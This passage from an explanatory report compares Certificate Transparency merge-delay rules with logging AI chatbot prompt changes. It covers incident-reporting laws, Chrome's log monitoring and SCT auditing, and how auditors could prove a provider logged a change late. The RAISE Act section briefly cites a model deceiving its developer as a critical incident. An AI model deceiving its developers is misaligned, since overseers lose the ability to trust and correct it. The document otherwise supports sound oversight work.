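Without such a check, a provider could withhold anything embarrassing by calling it a security matter. Chromium's documentation on Certificate Transparency similarly explains that logs must contain full certificates because attackers and dishonest certificate authorities could use hidden details to conceal harmful ones. To keep less secret, a provider could hash the sensitive line separately and publish the rest of the prompt immediately.

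Disclosure deadlines for AI services could often be much shorter than the 90 days Apple allows itself for publishing server images. A provider controls its own servers and can usually patch all of them within hours or days, while a software company has to wait for customers to install an update. A longer deadline makes sense when the same attack works on other companies' models, or on models that customers run themselves.

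### What the law requires

Several state laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a law that covers such reports.

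| Rule | Usual deadline for a first report | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act, New York | 72 hours after establishing or reasonably believing that an incident occurred | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | 15 days after becoming aware | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
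| EU code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | 15 days after becoming aware of the model's involvement | 10 days for a death; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will probably have little effect on one large group of high-risk systems before December 2, 2027. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Article 73* gives the current text. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment postponed the main obligations for that group until the December date. Article 73 is in a different chapter from those obligations, but the postponement also covers the rules for classifying systems as high-risk.

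The deadlines for general-purpose models come from the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The AI Act itself requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers begin on August 2, 2026.

None of these deadlines would require a provider to report a routine prompt edit. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident as one involving death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Neither Grok's replies about South Africa nor Claude Code's forgetfulness seems to qualify.

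The deadlines also start when a company learns of an incident. SB 53's 15 days run from discovery, according to the copy of the statute published by Counsel Stack, so a harmful change could be live for a month before the period began. An analysis for the California State Assembly instead describes the 15 days as running from the incident itself. The reports go to officials rather than the public. Both states exempt them from public records laws and plan annual summaries without company names, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York.

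New York's law comes closer to requiring publication before serving, because a developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. The law lists the release date and intended uses among the report's contents, but not system prompts or classifier thresholds. If the developer redacts part of a report, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. This redaction rule would also suit log entries that contain only a hash.

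The European rules also offer a model for late, hurried entries. Article 73 allows companies to submit an incomplete report first and a complete one later. Companies that follow the code of practice must update their reports on unresolved incidents at least every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving them. An AI provider could likewise log the digest, activation time and reason code immediately, then add a fuller explanation after the emergency.

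Article 73 may make careful logging useful during the repair. A provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. An emergency fix may not count as an investigation, but it could still destroy evidence. A provider that had logged the faulty bundle's digest and kept a copy of the bundle could apply the patch and later give investigators the exact version that failed.

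## How could an outsider tell that a change was logged late?

An outsider can prove that a change was logged late by showing that it was in use before its log entry was public. For certificates, the log's own signed data usually contain everything needed to check this. An AI service's log can show when an entry was published, but evidence of when the change was first used has to come from another source.

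### Twenty-eight hours behind

On October 21, 2024, Andrew Ayer reported that Sectigo's certificate log Sabre 2025h1 was missing its 24-hour deadline. His evidence, in Ayer (2024), in *Sabre 2025h1 MMD violation*, was a simple subtraction. The log had stamped entry 68,595,972 at 11:51:50 UTC on October 20. The checkpoint at that size carried a time of 15:48:44 on October 21. Both times are stored in milliseconds since the start of 1970:

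1,729,525,724,217 − 1,729,425,110,336 = 100,613,881 milliseconds, or 27 hours 57 minutes.

Sectigo could hardly dispute this, because its own log had produced both numbers and signed them.

The choice of checkpoint matters. Every later checkpoint also covers the entry, so comparing it with one from the following week would make any log look a week late. A monitor needs the first checkpoint that covers the entry or, better still, the last one that doesn't. (Entry numbers start from zero, so a checkpoint of size 68,595,972 stops just short of entry 68,595,972. Ayer's may have been of the second kind.)

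Ayer's monitor had first detected the problem about 18 hours before he wrote, when the delay was around 26 hours. Joe DeBlasio of Chrome replied within seven minutes that Chrome's systems had detected it too. Let's Encrypt stopped sending certificates to the log, and about an hour after Ayer's message Sectigo blocked all submissions so that the log could catch up. Sectigo reopened it on October 23, nearly 39 hours later. If Chrome counted the pause as downtime, it was well over the 21.6 hours allowed in 90 days, but DeBlasio had agreed that pausing would be prudent.

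Sectigo learned of the problem from Ayer's email. Its software was already recording the relevant measurements, but nobody had set up an effective alert. Rob Stradling, by then at Sectigo, thought a major cause was that 90-day certificates issued from October 3 onward would expire in 2025, which brought them into this log's range. The database couldn't keep up, and adding resources didn't fix the problem. By October 31 the delay was back to about 13.5 hours, and DeBlasio warned that the log could miss its deadline again by the following Monday.

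Sectigo's log missed its deadline again in 2025. *Sabre2025h1 MMD violations* (DeBlasio, 2025) reports that Chrome collected several hundred late certificates in February and asked Sectigo to stop accepting more. Sectigo did so about six and a half hours later. It also tightened its submission limits that week (Katerbarg, 2025, *Stricter rate limits enabled on Sabre and Mammoth log shards*). The log was still late again for 28 hours in March. The delay was easy to measure each time, but eliminating it required a different database.

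### How Chrome catches a late log

Chrome's compliance monitor, Monologue, checks each log's availability, the consistency of its tree and whether it includes certificates on time. Some checks run almost in real time. Google also asks log operators to accept certificates from a "Merge Delay Monitor" authority, which lets Chrome submit a test certificate at a known time and measure how long it takes to appear.

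Security engineers take turns handling the alerts, and Acer says they aim to respond within 24 hours. They review open incidents weekly. A log with a one-minute maximum merge delay could therefore be late for most of a day before anyone at Chrome had to act.

The second system, SCT auditing, starts from the receipts (SCTs) that browsers encounter. A browser could check that a log had added a certificate as promised by requesting an inclusion proof, but the request would show the log's operator which website the user was visiting. *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020) proposes that browsers instead send a sample of SCTs to Google, which compares them with its own copy of the logs' contents.

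Chrome now has three settings for this, which DeBlasio explained in a thread started by Wang (2022), in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*:

- With enhanced Safe Browsing (Chrome's protection against dangerous sites), Chrome uploads the certificate, its SCTs and the website's name for a small sample of connections.
- With the default protection, Chrome looks up a sampled SCT in a way that partly hides which one it is asking about. It uploads the details only if Google should know the SCT but doesn't.
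- With Safe Browsing off, Chrome does no auditing.

Chrome's Chris Thompson told Lehmkuhl (2024), in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, that Chrome samples one connection in 10,000. That was enough to catch the Sabre problem. If a log hid a certificate that appeared in 50,000 connections, each with an independent chance of being sampled, Chrome would have about a 99% chance of checking it at least once. For a certificate used against 100 people, the chance would be 1%. DeBlasio accepted in the same discussion that auditing works for accidental failures but isn't effective against a targeted attack.

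Even so, the receipts greatly affect who can be blamed. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, used a program that searches for attacks on a formal model of the system, and found that ordinary Certificate Transparency can identify the guilty party only if the log is honest. SCT auditing removes the need for that assumption, because an SCT together with a failed inclusion proof exposes the log. Having people compare checkpoints does not, because a log can show everybody the same tree and still leave out a certificate it promised to include.

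### Can timestamps alone prove lateness?

In May 2026, Ayer found entries in another log whose timestamps implied a missed deadline. As Philippe Boneff understood it, one entry's timestamp was earlier than that of the entry just before it by more than the maximum merge delay (MMD). The operator said that no submitter had ever received signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) for the entries. Chrome's rule covers only certificates for which a log has issued an SCT, so it was unclear whether the log had broken that rule.

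In *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*, Ayer (2026) argued that a certificate log had violated its maximum merge delay (MMD), the time it has to publish a certificate after issuing a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), even though the SCT's signature was not available. Under RFC 6962, each timestamped entry corresponds to an SCT, so by signing a checkpoint over the entry, the log had in effect confirmed that the SCT existed. Ayer also worried that a dishonest log could help a distrusted certificate authority by backdating its new certificates. When Chrome stops trusting an authority, it can still accept that authority's older certificates, and it judges their age by the earliest SCT. Anyone who reads the log can spot a date that is wrong by more than the MMD, but outsiders would probably never obtain the backdated SCT.

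Boneff replied that this type of log issues an SCT only after adding the entry, so an odd timestamp doesn't show that anyone held a broken promise. An entry that readers can't fetch would be closer to an availability problem. He may be right about what happened in this log. As a rule of evidence, though, Ayer's position seems better, because otherwise an operator could avoid blame by keeping the SCT to itself. (Ayer didn't want the log rejected. The violation was short and the operator had already made changes.)

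Short deadlines limit how far a log's operator can backdate an entry without leaving evidence. With a 24-hour maximum merge delay (MMD), the operator can backdate an entry by 23 hours and still appear to have met the deadline. With a one-minute MMD, the limit is not much more than a minute.

### Why a chatbot's answer is harder to date

Unlike a certificate, a chatbot's answer normally carries no receipt or timestamp. The provider supplies both the log entry and the activation time, so it can submit the entry late and claim that the change went live later than it did. In the running example, the new prompt went live at 10:05 and its entry appeared at 10:50. If the provider wrote "live from 10:51" in the entry, the change would appear to have been logged before it went live.

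Chrome checks certificate logs by submitting a test certificate and timing how long it takes to appear. That won't work here either, because an outsider can't add a test prompt to somebody else's chatbot.

The signed receipts in Beshane's prototype are closer to what an auditor would need. Each receipt is tied to a request and to a stored record of the policy decision. A customer who keeps the receipt can challenge the operator to produce that record and an inclusion proof. But Beshane says the prototype doesn't authenticate timestamps supplied to it or prove that a model ran, so a customer would still need independent evidence of the time.

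### What each kind of evidence proves

An outsider can prove that a change was logged late by showing that somebody was using it by a certain time and that the log still had no entry for it after that. They don't need to know exactly when the change went live.

| Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| A witnessed checkpoint that covers the entry | The entry existed by the time of the witnesses' signatures |
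| A witnessed checkpoint that doesn't yet cover it | Those witnesses had not seen the entry in the log by that time |
| A signed response that names the new bundle | The provider said the bundle was in use by the time the response existed |
| Attestation of the new bundle | A server had loaded the bundle by the time the report existed |
| The provider's stated activation time | Only what the provider claims |

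If the second row makes an entry look late when it wasn't, the provider can easily show this by producing an earlier checkpoint that covers the entry and has enough witness signatures.

A monitor shouldn't judge whether an entry was logged late by when it downloaded the entry. Sigsum (2021) described an attack in which somebody keeps giving a monitor old checkpoints while users accept newer ones. The monitor finds a new entry very late or never, and it can't point to any misbehaviour by the log or the witnesses. A second set of Sigsum notes (2021) describes one remedy, a checkpoint time that witnesses roughly verify. This lets a monitor tell that its view is out of date before it accuses anyone of lateness.

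Trail of Bits found that a compromised WhatsApp server could reuse an attestation report indefinitely. A provider could use the same weakness to hide a late log entry by presenting yesterday's report for the old prompt. Replaying a report can't produce a false accusation of late logging, however. If a report for the new prompt exists at 10:10, a server had loaded that prompt by 10:10, however old the report is. The server may not have answered any users by then, so the best evidence is a report from a connection that also returned an answer.

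The outsider also has to prove when the response arrived, since anyone can put a false time on a file. An independent timestamp authority can sign a digest of the response together with the current time. Sigstore's *Timestamps* explains that the project moved to this arrangement because the first version of its log took the time from its own internal clock, which outsiders couldn't verify. The recorded time also wasn't part of the hash tree, so the operator could have altered it undetected.

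The order of signing and timestamping also matters. *RFC 9921*, the RFC Editor's standard for attaching these timestamps to signed data, covers both orders. If the provider includes a timestamp in the material it signs, the signature must be later than the timestamp. An auditor who wants to prove that a prompt was already in use needs the authority to timestamp the finished signature instead, because the signature must then be earlier than the timestamp.

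### Catching the 10:05 prompt

Suppose an auditor sends the chatbot a question every ten minutes. Each answer comes with a signed statement naming the bundle that produced it, and the auditor has each statement timestamped immediately. Witnesses sign a new checkpoint every five minutes.

| Observation | Recorded time |
|---|---|
| Last answer under the old prompt | 10:00 |
| First answer under the new prompt | 10:10 |
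| Last checkpoint without the entry | 10:45 |
| First checkpoint with the entry | 10:50 |

The entry was still missing 35 minutes after the first answer under the new prompt. If the timestamp authority's clock and the witnesses' clocks could each be wrong by a minute, the auditor has to subtract two minutes and can prove an exposure window of at least 33 minutes. The upper limit is 52 minutes (50 plus two), provided that the auditor's account got the prompt as early as anyone else's. The true figure is 45 minutes. A claim that the prompt went live at 10:51 is false.

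Shorter windows can escape. If the auditor asks every P seconds, the log publishes every C seconds, and the two clocks can be wrong by e₁ and e₂, the auditor is certain to prove use before publication only when the exposure window is longer than

P + C + 2(e₁ + e₂).

The clock errors count twice because they can shrink the recorded gap, and the auditor must still subtract the same allowance from that gap to be safe. In the example, the threshold is 10 + 5 + 4 = 19 minutes. It falls to 74 seconds with a question every minute, checkpoints every ten seconds and clocks accurate to a second.

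If the rules allow some delay, it must be added to the shortest gap an auditor can be sure of detecting. Under a one-minute limit, even this faster auditor could be sure of proving a violation only if the entry appeared more than 134 seconds after activation. Under a 24-hour limit, the threshold for an auditor asking once an hour would be slightly over 25 hours. A rule that allows no delay is simpler to check if every answer must come with an inclusion proof, because any answer without a valid proof is a violation and nobody has to compare clocks.

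The formula also works only if the change is still live when the auditor asks the next question. If a prompt were added at 10:02 and removed at 10:07, between two questions, the auditor's records would not show it. They also would not show a pilot that excluded the auditor's account, and a provider that recognised the account could exclude it deliberately.

Sampling from ordinary users, as Chrome does, would help with both. At one response in 10,000, a service sending 1,000 responses a second would generate a report every ten seconds on average. A pilot with 1% of the traffic would generate one about every 17 minutes. Privacy should be easier to protect than it is for browsing, because the report needs only the bundle's digest, the signature and the time. A digest shared by millions of people reveals almost nothing about any of them, and an auditor would want to know about a digest that only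 one person had received.

### Testing behaviour instead

Without signed statements, outsiders can only test whether the answers have changed. Suppose a chatbot adds a certain warning to 20% of its answers, and a new prompt raises this to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, a tester needs about 290 answers from before the change and 290 from after it. At one question a minute, the second group takes almost five hours to collect. Even in hindsight, the tester's estimate of when the change took effect could easily be wrong by an hour.

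A sudden, obvious change, such as the one in Grok's replies about South Africa, is much easier to date than a gradual rollout, where hardly any of the tester's questions reach the new version in the first minutes. Behavioural tests are better suited to helping an auditor choose which days of the log to examine.

### What happens after a missed deadline?

When a certificate log appears to have missed a deadline, Chrome first investigates internally, partly to rule out a fault in its own monitoring, and may contact the log's operator. A public discussion follows on Chrome's mailing list. Chrome may ask the operator to stop taking submissions, as it did with the Sabre log. Martijn Katerbarg of Sectigo later wrote that stricter limits on submissions seemed "the lesser of two evils" compared with missed deadlines.

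The most serious consequence for an approved log is retirement, after which it no longer counts as a source of new SCTs. Chrome's description of log states says that Chrome reserves retirement for a "serious or sustained pattern" of problems, and treats such patterns as having the highest possible severity because it can't distinguish deliberate violations from accidents. None of the five late-merging failures in Ayer's count led to a log's retirement. Let's Encrypt (2025) points out that retirement also disrupts those who depend on the log and leaves fewer logs for everyone else. In October 2025, Chrome updated its policy to explain more about how it judges severity (DeBlasio, 2025, *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy*).

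| Consequence | Certificate logs | AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Yes, usually on Chrome's mailing list | Yes, from users, researchers and reporters |
| Pause in new submissions or changes | Yes, at Chrome's request or the operator's choice | No established equivalent |
| Rejection of a new applicant | Yes, for serious or sustained violations | No established equivalent |
| Loss of trusted status | Yes | No established equivalent |
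| Automatic refusal by the user's device | Yes, for certificates without enough valid SCTs | In WhatsApp's and Apple's systems, for unlogged server software |

The empty places for AI services aren't surprising, since these services have no common deadline for logging configuration changes. The legal deadlines described earlier concern serious incidents. WhatsApp's and Apple's checks carry no penalty for a provider that logs an entry late.

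Retiring a certificate log is a penalty that would also be hard to copy for AI services, because the web can manage without one log but a business that has built its products on one AI provider can't quickly replace it. Large customers could instead write milder penalties into their contracts, such as a refund for late entries or an outside review after repeated late entries.

Such a contract should treat a false activation time much more severely than lateness. An entry that the provider admits is late still completes the record. But if a signed answer shows that the prompt was live 40 minutes before the stated time, and clock error can't explain the gap, customers have reason to doubt the provider's other entries.
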